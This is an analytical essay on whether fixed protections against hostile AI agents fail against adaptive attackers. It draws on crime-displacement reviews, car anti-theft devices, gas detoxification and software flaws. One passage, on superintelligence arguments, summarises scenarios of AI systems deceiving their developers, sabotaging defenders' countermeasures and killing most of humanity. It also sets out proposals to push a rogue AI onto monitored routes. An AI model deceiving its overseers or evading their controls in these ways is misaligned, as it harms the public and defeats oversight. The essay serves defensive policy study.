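# Adaptive attackers and the limits of static societal hardening

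## What is static hardening, and why might an adaptive attacker defeat it?

Static hardening is protection that defenders install in advance and don't change in response to attacks. Several researchers have proposed hardening as a way for societies to prepare for hostile AI agents. AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. Society would strengthen likely targets, such as power grids, hospitals, payment systems and suppliers of synthetic DNA, before an attack, and so depend less on stopping every dangerous AI system during its development. The standard objection is that an attacker who watches the defence and changes plans will find a way round it. Police forces, banks, airports and software engineers faced versions of this problem before AI agents existed.

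### Terms

The word hardening comes from computer security. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source software security, defines it in its glossary as any process that reduces vulnerabilities. The glossary also quotes a narrower definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): eliminating a means of attack by patching flaws and turning off nonessential services. Fitting a deadbolt to a front door is an everyday example of hardening.

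Hardening is static when it does not change in response to attacks, as a garden wall stays the same height however many people climb over it. An adaptive attacker observes a defence and changes target, method or timing because of it. For example, a shoplifter might notice the camera above the perfume shelf and come back on a Saturday, when the crowd blocks its view.

The attack surface is all the points at which someone can attack a system or a society. For a house, it includes the doors and windows, the spare key under the flowerpot, and the neighbour who would lend a key to someone posing as a gas worker. New technology can enlarge it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI agents have attack surfaces that the underlying models lack, because agents plan over many steps and connect to outside tools.

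Displacement occurs when a protective measure causes attackers to shift to other places, times, targets, methods or offences. For example, a cyclist buys a heavy lock, and the thief takes the bicycle next to it. Economists of terrorism call this substitution. How often it happens has to be measured. Iteration means repeated attempts on the same target, each informed by the failure of the last, as when a teenager guessing a parent's passcode rules out the birthday and tries the wedding anniversary.

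### Why harden society against other people's AI

The case for hardening begins with doubts about how well governments and developers can control which AI capabilities come into existence and who gets them. They can try, for example, by training models to refuse harmful requests or by releasing a model in stages. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call these measures capability-modifying interventions and expect them to weaken over time, partly because training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper. The computing used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, on an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. Some developers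 also release models without safeguards, and small teams that hold a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can remove its safeguards cheaply.

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments can track the most advanced AI systems by watching the few very expensive computing clusters that train them, but that keeping a fixed capability out of reach, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, is harder because the capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to put defensive measures in place. That time may be short. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, estimate that publicly available models trail the best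 ones by a few months at most.

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as adjusting the rest of society so that a capability already in circulation does less harm. They trace harm through five steps (development, diffusion, use, initial harm, impact) and look for measures that act just before each of the last three. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which trick particular employees into giving up access.

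- Avoid: the company makes staff names and contact details harder to find, or the state makes punishment credible, so that fewer criminals try.
- Defend: the company trains its staff, installs tools that flag suspect messages, and lets very few people open sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. The emails arrive, but fewer of them work.
- Remedy: the theft succeeds, and the company limits what follows from it, for instance by having kept misleading documents among the real ones.

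Avoidance and defence mostly depend on guessing the attacker's route correctly, so an attacker who changes course can defeat them. Anti-phishing training, for example, does not stop an attacker who bribes an employee instead. Many remedies work regardless of the route. Backup power, which Bernardi and colleagues list as a remedy for attacks on infrastructure, keeps a hospital running whether the grid failed through a phishing email, a bribe or a software flaw.

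*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plainer account of the same framework, compares adaptation with flood defences and road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, which the essay credits to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed norms on drink-driving. These are real successes, but neither comparison covers a hostile agent, which might study the defences and look for a weak point.

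### The objection in premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. Defenders decide what to protect, and how, from what they know at the time.
2. Money and attention run out before the attack surface does, so some points stay unprotected or weakly protected.
3. The attacker can observe the protection, if only by failing against it, and can change target, method or timing.
4. Failing and changing plans both cost the attacker little compared with the gain from a success.
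5. The protection does not change in response.
6. Therefore the attacker, given time, will succeed against something worth nearly as much as its original aim, and the protection will mostly have delayed or redirected the harm.

An adaptive attacker might defeat static hardening in three ways. It can search for an unprotected surface, perhaps a forgotten way into the target that the defenders strengthened. It can switch to a different target. Or it can keep attacking the same defense, adjusting its approach until something works.

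Each route depends on empirical conditions that vary from one kind of attack to another. Searching works only if gaps exist and the attacker can find them. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, describes a weakest-link problem that gives a reason to expect gaps. A firm hesitates to pay for protection because trouble can still reach it through less careful firms that share its networks. Switching makes sense only if the next target is worth the trouble. Iterating works only if the attacker survives its failures with its access and resources intact.

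*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) criticises preset controls on training data, model outputs and user access because they rely on assumptions about what attackers can do, which become less reliable as AI agents improve. This criticism is about safeguards on AI models, but the same reasoning applies to those protecting a hospital network or a payment system.

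The objection takes a more extreme form in arguments about superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with others, describes AI systems that deceive their developers and eventually kill most of humanity. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that defence should "armor the sheep" more and hunt the wolves less. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) concedes that careful preparation by a rival, friendly AI could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons. He worries that the stronger system would think of a strategy the defenders had missed or would sabotage their countermeasures. Abram Demski adds in the same discussion that a superintelligence's chosen method would probably be better than any specific plan people can devise. Assuming an attacker that much abler than everyone else almost amounts to assuming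 it will find a way past the defences, so evidence about burglars or fraudsters can hardly count against this argument, though it is relevant to attackers of more ordinary ability.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, accepts that a rogue AI would adapt to defensive measures and work against them, but still recommends hardening. On this view, defenders don't need to outsmart the system if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around, such as through hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation or energy plants that people can shut down by hand. Gruetzemacher builds on work by Vermeer and Heitzenrater at RAND, who want security engineering to force a superintelligent attacker onto routes with a high chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people. Displacement then helps the defender, because the attacker moves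 to routes the defender would prefer, but only if people monitor those routes well.

### Two illustrations

The figures in this part are invented, and serve only to show how the objection works.

Suppose an attacker can choose one of five targets. The attacker's expected gain from each target is the target's value times the chance of success, and society loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Expected loss |
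|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| B | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| C | 120 | 25% | 30 |
| D | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| E | 200 | 5% | 10 |

The attacker picks A, and the expected loss is 50. The defenders then spend their whole budget on A and cut the chance of success there from 50% to 5%. The loss would fall to 5 if the attacker stayed with A, but an adaptive attacker moves to B, so it falls only to 40. The expected loss is the largest value of *p* × *v* across the targets, so work on the best target alone can never reduce it below the expected loss at the second best. Halving the chance of success at all five targets would have cut the loss further, to 25.

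The result depends heavily on the gap between the targets. If none of the other four had offered more than 10, the same work on A would have cut the loss from 50 to 10. The result also depends on the resources an attack takes. If every attack took resources worth 45 to the attacker, A would have been the only target worth attacking, and hardening it would have ended the attacks. Displacement can also increase the loss, because the attacker's gain and society's loss need not match. If an attack on B brought the attacker an expected 40 but caused society an expected loss of 70, protecting A would raise the loss from 50 to 70.

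The second illustration is an attacker who tries repeatedly. If each try independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, which looks like strong protection, 100 tries give a 63% chance of at least one success and 500 tries give 99%. Making the protection ten times stronger, so that *p* is 0.1%, lowers the chance for 500 tries to 39%, but it is 63% again after 1,000 tries. When tries are independent, then, stronger static protection makes the attacker fail more times, on average, before succeeding. How much that helps the defender depends on how much time and how many resources each failure takes.

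Real attempts are rarely independent, and dependence can help either the defender or the attacker. Suppose nine in ten systems are immune to a method, and the tenth has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt. The average chance of success on a first attempt is still 1%, but against a randomly chosen system the total chance never exceeds 10%, however many attempts the attacker makes, because repeating the method cannot work on the immune systems. Learning helps the attacker. An attacker who remembers which of 100 equally likely codes have failed is certain to succeed by the hundredth attempt, compared with a 63% chance when guessing independently. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by one percentage point (1%, then 2%, then 3%), twenty attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 1%.

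Defenders can also learn from failed attacks. If each try has a 1% chance of success, and each failure carries a 10% risk that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good, the attacker has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, no matter how long they are willing to keep trying.

### Protection that changes

Few advocates propose protection that never changes. NIST's glossary entry for *proactive cyber defense* describes the hardening of devices and networks as a continuous process. Jackson wants infrastructure operators to set limits on the AI behaviour their systems can tolerate, and to adjust those limits as they learn more. Bernardi and colleagues include a three-step cycle in their framework: society identifies and assesses the risks, does the same for possible responses, then implements the suitable ones and measures how well they work to inform the next risk assessment.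 They call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to carry out this cycle.

The objection is therefore mistaken if it assumes that defenders plan to build protections and never revise them. It keeps some force, because every protection is static between revisions. In the earlier example, the attacker's chance of success rises by one percentage point after each failure. If the defenders change the protection after every fifth try, and the attacker has to start again from 1%, the chance of a success within twenty tries falls from 90% to 46%. This effect depends on the number of tries between revisions. Defenders have five weeks for each revision against a burglar who tries once a week, but only five minutes against a program that tries once a minute.

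Societies have often been slow to respond to known harms. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades after its harms were widely understood, and they warn that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can act. Computer security offers a more hopeful precedent. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that early internet worms upset the balance between attackers and defenders so badly that 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and that bug bounties, automated testing and better patching later contained the problem. Defenders did adjust to adaptive attackers, but only after a good deal of damage. There is little comparable experience with AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested".

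It is unsettled how quickly defences must change and what should change them. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) treats each failure as information for improving the defence, and expects AI attackers to adapt at machine speed, which would leave most committees and many security teams too slow to keep up. Simple mechanisms can be very fast, such as a bank card that locks after three wrong PINs. The lock works immediately and requires no judgement, but it protects only against the kind of guessing its designers anticipated. It does not stop an attacker who phones the cardholder and asks for the PIN. Defending against that attacker requires some way to notice the new method and respond to it, and researchers disagree about whether this requires an agent.

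## How often does crime move when a target is protected?

Critics of crime prevention have long argued that protecting a target only moves crime elsewhere. They say a lock or a patrol doesn't change an offender's motives, so a burglar deterred from one street will go to the next. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, connect this view with theories that explain crime by unemployment, subcultural values or a lack of economic opportunity. Some criminologists call it the hydraulic view because it treats crime as a fluid that pressure can move but not reduce.

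In rational choice theory, by contrast, an offender decides whether to commit a crime by weighing effort and risk against reward, so protecting a target might move crime, reduce it, or do both. Evaluators can test the two views by counting crimes in and around a place before and after it is protected.

### Kinds of displacement

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, distinguishes six kinds of displacement. The examples come from studies that it reviewed.

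- Place: offenders avoid a police patrol and carry on nearby.
- Time: offenders who think a patrol scheme is temporary wait for it to end.
- Target: after a scheme to mark household property, burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose.
- Method: pirates changed their tactics when guardianship at sea increased.
- Offence: after residents installed devices against burglary, robbery and the theft of vehicles and bicycles increased.
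- Offender: after the port of Rotterdam tightened security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, for instance by supplying access cards.

Displaced crime may be milder or more serious than the crime it replaces, a difference that a simple count of offences would not show. The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, compares burglars who turn to petty theft with burglars who turn to armed robbery. Criminologists call the first switch benign displacement and the second malign displacement.

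Protection can also reduce crime where nobody installed it. Ronald Clarke and David Weisburd called this diffusion of benefits in 1994. Their definition, quoted by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, covers places, people, offences and times that the measure did not target. They proposed two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement. In deterrence, offenders hear about a new measure, don't know how far it extends, and stay away from more places than it covers. If a few houses on a street get alarms, for example, a burglar who can't tell which ones might avoid the whole street. In discouragement, offenders come to believe that the reward no longer justifies the effort.

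### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a setting to make crime there harder, riskier or less rewarding. Examples include locks, alarms, cameras and street closures, and most of these measures are static hardening. Many evaluations covered several offences or areas, so the review had 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of these and diffusion of benefits in 27%, so at least 47% showed neither.

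These percentages do not measure how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. A rise in burglary in the next street would count as displacement whether it involved two burglaries or two hundred. Some rises might also have had another cause. The Center cautions that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions.

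The breakdown by type comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. The breakdown covers 572 of the 574 observations and has no row for displacement to new offenders.

| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
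| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| Total | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The near tie between displacement and diffusion in the bottom row depends on the observations about place. For each of the other four types, displacement was more common than diffusion. Together, they show displacement in 84 of 300 observations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). This is less reassuring than the overall result, because an adaptive attacker can change method or target without going anywhere. The rates in the smaller rows are uncertain, though. Reclassifying a single observation about time would change the rate for that type by three percentage points, and evaluators may have checked for these types mainly where they already suspected a problem.

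Guerette and Bowers had enough data to compare the crime that moved with the crime prevented in only 13 of the evaluations. When crime moved to nearby areas, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the measures still reduced crime overall on average. The comparison covered only crime that moved to another place.

Earlier reviews had also found that displacement was usually partial. John Eck reviewed 33 studies in 1993 and found substantial displacement in only three. A year later, René Hesseling reviewed 55 studies, 40% of which reported no displacement. The other 60% reported at least some, so Hesseling's figures are evidence against the claim that crime always moves, but they don't support the claim that it rarely does.

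Bowers and Johnson then reviewed studies of policing concentrated in small areas, such as extra patrols and crackdowns, with Guerette and others. They found 44 studies, of which 16 had the data needed to combine their results statistically in a meta-analysis. For each of the 16, they divided the number of crimes before the intervention by the number after it, then divided that ratio by the same ratio for a comparison area. A figure above 1 means that crime fell relative to the comparison area.

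Some studies offered several results, so Bowers and colleagues calculated the averages twice, first using the most favourable result from each study and then the least favourable. The most favourable results gave averages of 1.39 for the policed areas and 1.14 for their surroundings, or about 28% and 12% fewer crimes than expected. The least favourable gave 1.15 and 1.04, or about 13% and 4% fewer. The 4% reduction could easily be due to chance, but even the least favourable results showed no average increase in crime in the surrounding areas.

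The type of policing may also matter. Schemes that mainly added officers left nearby crime unchanged on average, with a ratio of 1.00. Schemes in which police studied a particular problem and designed a response had a ratio of 1.07, but there were only six such studies, so this too could be chance.

Later reviews had similar findings. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of measures covering areas larger than a crime hot spot and concluded that displacement was uncommon at this scale too. The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises 65 studies of policing at crime hot spots, 27 of them randomised trials, and reports that crime in adjacent areas was more likely to fall than to rise. These reviews share some studies and authors, so their agreement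 is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

CREST's newer review, which covers research published up to March 2021, appears to find much more displacement. Of 69 studies that tried to measure it, 38 (55%) found some. Part of the gap between this and Guerette and Bowers's 26% probably arises because CREST counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted observations. A study that checks six neighbouring areas and finds displacement in one adds one positive result out of six when reviewers count observations, but one out of one when they count studies.

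CREST still concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. This comparison is weak because researchers may be more likely to measure diffusion when they already have some sign of it. Bowers and colleagues had noticed that evaluators look for displacement much more often than for diffusion. About half of their 44 studies reached no conclusion about diffusion, while only 7% reached none about displacement. In total, more of CREST's studies found displacement than found diffusion.

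### Measuring how much crime moved

Counting the studies that found displacement doesn't show whether a measure was worth having. For that, evaluators need to compare the change in the surroundings with the gain in the protected area. Bowers and Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient for this purpose in 2003, in work on residential burglary:

(B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of crimes in the protected area, B the number in its surroundings, and C the number in a control area that the measure should not affect. The numbers 0 and 1 mean before and after the measure. Dividing by C adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as a general fall in burglary.

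In a hypothetical case, crimes fall from 100 to 60 in the protected area (A) and rise from 100 to 110 in its surroundings (B), while C stays at 200. The numerator is 110/200 − 100/200 = 0.05, and the denominator is 60/200 − 100/200 = −0.20. The quotient is 0.05 / −0.20 = −0.25, which means displacement offset a quarter of the reduction. The net reduction is 40 − 10 = 30 crimes.

When crime in the protected area has fallen relative to the control, a negative quotient suggests displacement and a positive one suggests diffusion. At −1, the increase in crime in the surrounding area cancels the whole gain, as the hydraulic view predicts. Below −1, the protection has made things worse overall. Above +1, the surrounding area benefited more than the protected area did.

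The choice of control area can greatly change the result. Suppose that in the same example crime in C had fallen from 200 to 180. A and B would then each be expected to fall by the same 10%, to 90 crimes, without any intervention. A had 30 fewer crimes than that and B had 20 more, so the quotient becomes −0.67 and the net reduction shrinks from 30 crimes to 10, although nothing in A or B has changed. The quotient is also unreliable when the protected area barely improved, because the denominator is then close to zero and a few chance crimes nearby can produce a huge value.

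A project in Lancashire, England, is a real example of diffusion. The police and their partners combined enforcement with youth outreach and better lighting and fencing in a deprived neighbourhood. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 in the surrounding area, while they rose slightly in the comparison area, from 308 to 318. The COPS Office guide prints a quotient of 0.411 for this project, but its own figures give 0.26. Both values indicate diffusion, and 0.26 would mean that the surrounding area improved roughly a quarter as much as the target area. The guide estimates that the project prevented about 131 crimes in total.

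### What the studies could have missed

Most evaluators look for displaced crime in a ring around the protected area, so they may miss offenders who drive to another town. Displacement is also harder to detect in a large ring. Ten extra burglaries stand out in an area that normally has 100, but could not be told apart from ordinary variation in a district that has 2,000. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing concedes that its figures may undercount displacement, since offenders can move to places whose data the evaluator can't get, or switch to offences that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

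Criminologists reply that displacement should be easiest to find nearby. Offenders tend to prefer places they know, so most displaced crime should move only a short distance. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, according to the COPS Office guide. The review by Telep and colleagues offers a better answer because it covered larger areas, where an offender would have to travel further to escape the measure. It doesn't rule out small increases scattered over a wide region.

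Some evaluators have checked whether offenders switched to other offences. After banks in New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and researchers found no sign of a switch to bank robbery or other kinds of robbery. Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud by requiring new identification, again without apparent displacement to a range of other crimes. An evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, found that other offences fell in 21% to 25% of the zones around its sites and rose in no more than 5%. These results are more favourable than the 26% rate of displacement to other offences in Guerette and Bowers's data. But the regeneration programme did much more than install protection, and in all three cases researchers could check only the offences they had thought of and had records for.

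Displacement can also take time, and most evaluations follow a measure for less than two years. Bowers and Johnson studied a scheme that put gates across the alleys behind houses to keep burglars from the back doors. Burglars began to enter through the front more often, though not immediately, so a short study might have missed the change. Even so, burglary in the area fell substantially during the study. Few studies run long enough to show whether such reductions last for many years.

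Publication bias is another worry, because researchers and journals may prefer to report measures that worked. Bowers and colleagues tested for it with trim and fill, a method that assumes results should scatter evenly around the true average, estimates how many unfavourable results are missing, and adds them back. Using the most favourable choice of results, they estimated that eight were missing for the policed areas, and adding these lowered the ratio from 1.40 to 1.21. For the surroundings, they estimated that three were missing, and the ratio fell from 1.15 to 1.10. Using the least favourable choice, they found none missing for the surroundings.

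The authors concluded that publication bias was not a major concern. That is reasonable for the studies they had, but a correction based on 16 studies is rough, and it cannot account for displacement that evaluators never looked for. An experiment in Jersey City is one of the few studies designed mainly to measure displacement.

The quality of the evidence is also modest. Of the 44 studies in the 2011 review, 25 had no control area. The research organisation 3ie, which appraises reviews of this kind, gives both Bowers and colleagues and Telep and colleagues a confidence level of "low". However, Bowers and colleagues included five randomised trials, which weak methods should distort least, and in these the ratio for the surroundings was 1.15, or about 13% fewer crimes than expected. If poor design had been hiding displacement, the trials should have revealed more of it.

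When police target an area, crime nearby may fall simply because officers have arrested the people who would have committed it. Bowers and colleagues accept that their data cannot exclude this. They think it is unlikely to be the main explanation because Guerette and Bowers found a similar pattern for measures that mostly don't depend on arrests, such as locks and lighting.

These gaps mean the true rate of displacement could be a good deal higher than the reviews suggest, but it would have to be very much higher for the hydraulic view to be right. In the worked example with a stable control area, 10 of the 40 prevented crimes reappeared next door. For the measure to have achieved nothing, the other 30 would all have had to happen somewhere the evaluator didn't look. This could happen in a particular case, but it seems unlikely for most of the measures researchers have studied.

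The evidence is strongest on whether crime moves a short distance soon after a measure begins. *Hot Spots Policing*, a survey of the research, claims only that such policing does not inevitably lead to "immediate spatial displacement". Much less is known about whether crime shifts to other targets, methods or offenders. CREST considers this an important gap for crimes such as terrorism, where attackers choose their targets, tactics and recruits carefully.

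## When has fixed protection lasted?

Car theft provides some of the missing evidence on whether offenders switch targets. Police and insurers record which cars thieves steal, and governments have several times required manufacturers to fit the same kind of anti-theft device to every new car. Researchers can therefore see how long a device worked and whether thieves turned to cars without it.

### Steering locks in West Germany and Britain

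A steering-column lock stops anyone from steering a parked car without its key. From July 1961, West Germany required an anti-theft device on every new car and on all but the slowest new motorcycles, and manufacturers chose this lock. Vehicles already on the road had to have one by the end of June 1962. Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, found that vehicle thefts in 1963, the first full year after that deadline, were 20% lower than in 1960.

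An earlier study reported a much larger fall of 63% for cars alone. Webb explains that this was an error, because the German police figures included motorcycles before 1963 and excluded them afterwards. Separate figures for cars begin only in 1963, so nobody knows how far car theft fell at first.

The lock seems to have kept protecting cars even as total vehicle thefts rose. The theft rate for vehicles with four or more wheels, most of them cars, kept falling throughout the 1970s. Total thefts were back at their old level by 1970 and rose by 92% between 1969 and 1980, but the number of vehicles rose by 91% over the same period. Thieves had also turned to mopeds and motorcycles, which the lock protected less well and which made up 70% of all vehicle thefts by 1980.

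Moped and motorcycle theft then dropped sharply in the 1980s after West Germany introduced a helmet law, presumably because a thief without a helmet was easy to spot. If the lock had only been diverting a fixed number of thieves, some of them should have gone back to cars, but Webb found no sign of this. One suggested explanation is that protecting every car within a year had ended teenagers' habit of stealing cars, so few still knew how to do it or had friends who did.

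Britain fitted the same lock only to new cars, under a voluntary agreement that took full effect in January 1971. Vehicle thefts in 1973 were 42% higher than in 1969. The lock did protect the cars that had it. In a study sample, new cars fell from 20.9% of thefts to 5.1%. But over the same period the risk to older cars nearly doubled. Only 37% of cars in London had the lock in 1973, so thieves could easily find cars without it.

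British results from steering locks improved as old cars left the roads. Between 1980 and 1990, the rate of vehicle theft rose by about 21%, while the rate of theft from vehicles doubled. Some thieves may have switched from taking cars to taking their contents, though car stereos had also become more tempting and more victims were reporting such thefts. A growing share of stolen cars was never recovered, which suggests that the locks deterred joyriders more than professional thieves. *Reducing criminal opportunity*, a British government review, concludes that steering locks "checked rather than halted" the rise in theft.

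American evidence is weaker. In 1974, cars with the lock made up about 58% of those on the road and 45% of those stolen, so a car with the lock was roughly 40% less likely to be stolen than one without. Some of that difference probably has nothing to do with locks. Webb notes that older cars more often belong to poorer people, who are more likely to park on the street in areas with high crime.

### Britain's change of gas supply

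A more thorough form of protection removes the means of harm. During the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced the poisonous gas piped into homes with a non-toxic kind. Suicides in England and Wales fell 35%, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they kept rising in most other European countries. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, drew the lesson for crime prevention that opportunity can affect whether an act happens at all, as well as where and how.

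The timing supports a causal link. In *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, Kreitman (1976) found that suicides involving gas fell in every age and sex group as the gas became less toxic. Other suicides generally increased over the same years, markedly in some groups. Some people may therefore have turned to other means, but in England and Wales too few did so to offset the fall.

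The evidence from elsewhere is less clear. The same change seemed to have a smaller effect in Scotland and the Netherlands, and Clarke and Mayhew (1989) concluded in *Crime as Opportunity* that an unrelated rise in other suicides had masked it. They may be right, but national totals can't easily distinguish an unrelated rise from displacement. Burvill reports in *The Changing Pattern of Suicide by Gassing in Australia, 1910-1987* that the change brought no lasting fall for either sex, and that men turned to another means. Removing one means seems to have prevented deaths only where people did not readily turn to a substitute.

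The British case also differs from crime because it involved no adversary. Nobody was studying the new gas supply to find a way around it, and a person in a crisis is not pursuing a plan against a defender. The case is good evidence that a permanent change to everyday surroundings can prevent serious harm for years, but not that such a change would keep working against someone determined to get round it.

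### Trackers that thieves could not see

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. The device never changes, but it is only partly static protection because it works by prompting the police to respond.

American cars with LoJack carried no outward sign of it, so thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how this affected other people's cars. They found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available, while rates of other crimes hardly changed. This makes a general fall in crime an unlikely explanation and suggests that car thieves did not switch to other offences in large numbers.

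*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, reports that car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area. In central cities, every three Lojack transmitters prevented about one theft a year. Transmitter owners received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so people had little reason to buy as many as society needed.

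Only 1.5% to 2% of cars in the American study had LoJack, according to Gonzalez-Navarro (2008) in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*. So few could still matter because a thief who steals many cars will probably take one with a transmitter. If 2% of cars carry a transmitter and a thief steals 100 cars at random, the chance that at least one has it is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. The same arithmetic favours a persistent attacker against a weak lock, but here each additional theft adds to the thief's risk. Tracking did not guarantee an arrest, but arrests were three times as common for stolen cars with LoJack as for those without. The signals also led police to workshops that broke up stolen cars for parts, and police in Los Angeles closed 53 of them.

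In Mexico, thieves knew which cars had LoJack. From 2001, Ford fitted it to certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimates that the theft risk of these cars fell by 48%, or 119 fewer thefts a year on average. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 22 a year, so about 18% of the prevented thefts moved there. Thefts of other cars did not clearly rise, which suggests that thieves wanted particular models, perhaps for their parts.

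Even in Mexico, LoJack prevented far more thefts than it displaced. But some owners of unprotected cars were worse off there, whereas in the United States such owners benefited. The size of the loss is uncertain, because Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft concluded that other thefts replaced most of those prevented, while the published paper put the share at 18%.

### Immobilisers and how they aged

An engine immobiliser electronically prevents a car from starting without its own key. The European Union required one in every new passenger car from October 1998. In the Netherlands, the share of new cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. Alarms and central locking spread much more slowly.

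van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this sudden change to measure the device's effect. They compared Dutch theft rates from 1995 to 2008 for 24 car models, each of which manufacturers had sold both with and without it. Their statistical model allowed for the age of the car, the calendar year and the fact that thieves prefer some models. An immobiliser reduced a car's theft risk by an estimated 72%. Older cars without one suffered a 26% increase, although this second estimate is imprecise. The cost was about €1,500 for each theft prevented.

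Van Ours and Vollaard subtract 26 from 72 to get a net reduction of 46%. But the effect on total thefts depends on how many cars have the device. The table below applies their two estimates to different levels of coverage. It assumes that all cars began with the same risk and that the increase for unprotected cars was always 26%, although it probably varied as coverage grew.

| Cars with an immobiliser | Change in total thefts |
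|---|---|
| 25% | +1.5% |
| 50% | −23% |
| 75% | −47.5% |
| 90% | −62% |
| 100% | −72% |

On these assumptions, the device does not reduce total thefts while only a quarter of cars have it, and most of its benefit comes later. This fits Britain's early experience with steering locks, when protected cars became much less likely to be stolen but total thefts still rose.

The last Dutch cars built without immobilisers had lower theft rates than slightly older ones, possibly because thieves could not tell them from protected cars. Farrell and Brown (2015) note that attempted thefts began to fall later than completed ones, as one would expect if thieves kept trying for a while before giving up. They add that crime fell disproportionately among adolescents, who as novices may be easier to deter. In Australia and Canada, car theft fell first in the regions that introduced immobilisers first.

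In the first years of car immobilisers, thieves rarely defeated them and usually had to steal the key instead. According to van Ours and Vollaard, thieves found an electronic way round them after about ten years, but it took preparation and technical knowledge, so most casual offenders still could not use it. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Researchers Crack Popular Anti-Theft Protection for Cars* reports that academic researchers also broke an immobiliser used in many common models, in some cases within minutes. Keyless entry later gave thieves another electronic route.

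The wave of Kia and Hyundai thefts in the United States arose because many cars had no immobiliser, not because immobilisers had stopped working. The country had never required them, and the two companies left them out of many of the models they sold there after 2010. These cars were easy to recognise, and thieves began to target them in large numbers about a decade later. Knowledge of the gap then spread among the kind of young offenders whom immobilisers had previously deterred.

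### Can defenders use up the flaws in software?

A car lock faces new thieves and new tools for as long as the car exists. Software might be different, because a program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws. If defenders could find and fix them all, they would complete at least one part of society's hardening.

The number may be very large. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 mistakes per thousand lines of code, and ten to a hundred times fewer after thorough review. At those rates, a reviewed program of ten million lines would still contain 300 to 20,000 mistakes. Only some of these are vulnerabilities, meaning they weaken security, and attackers can make practical use of only some vulnerabilities.

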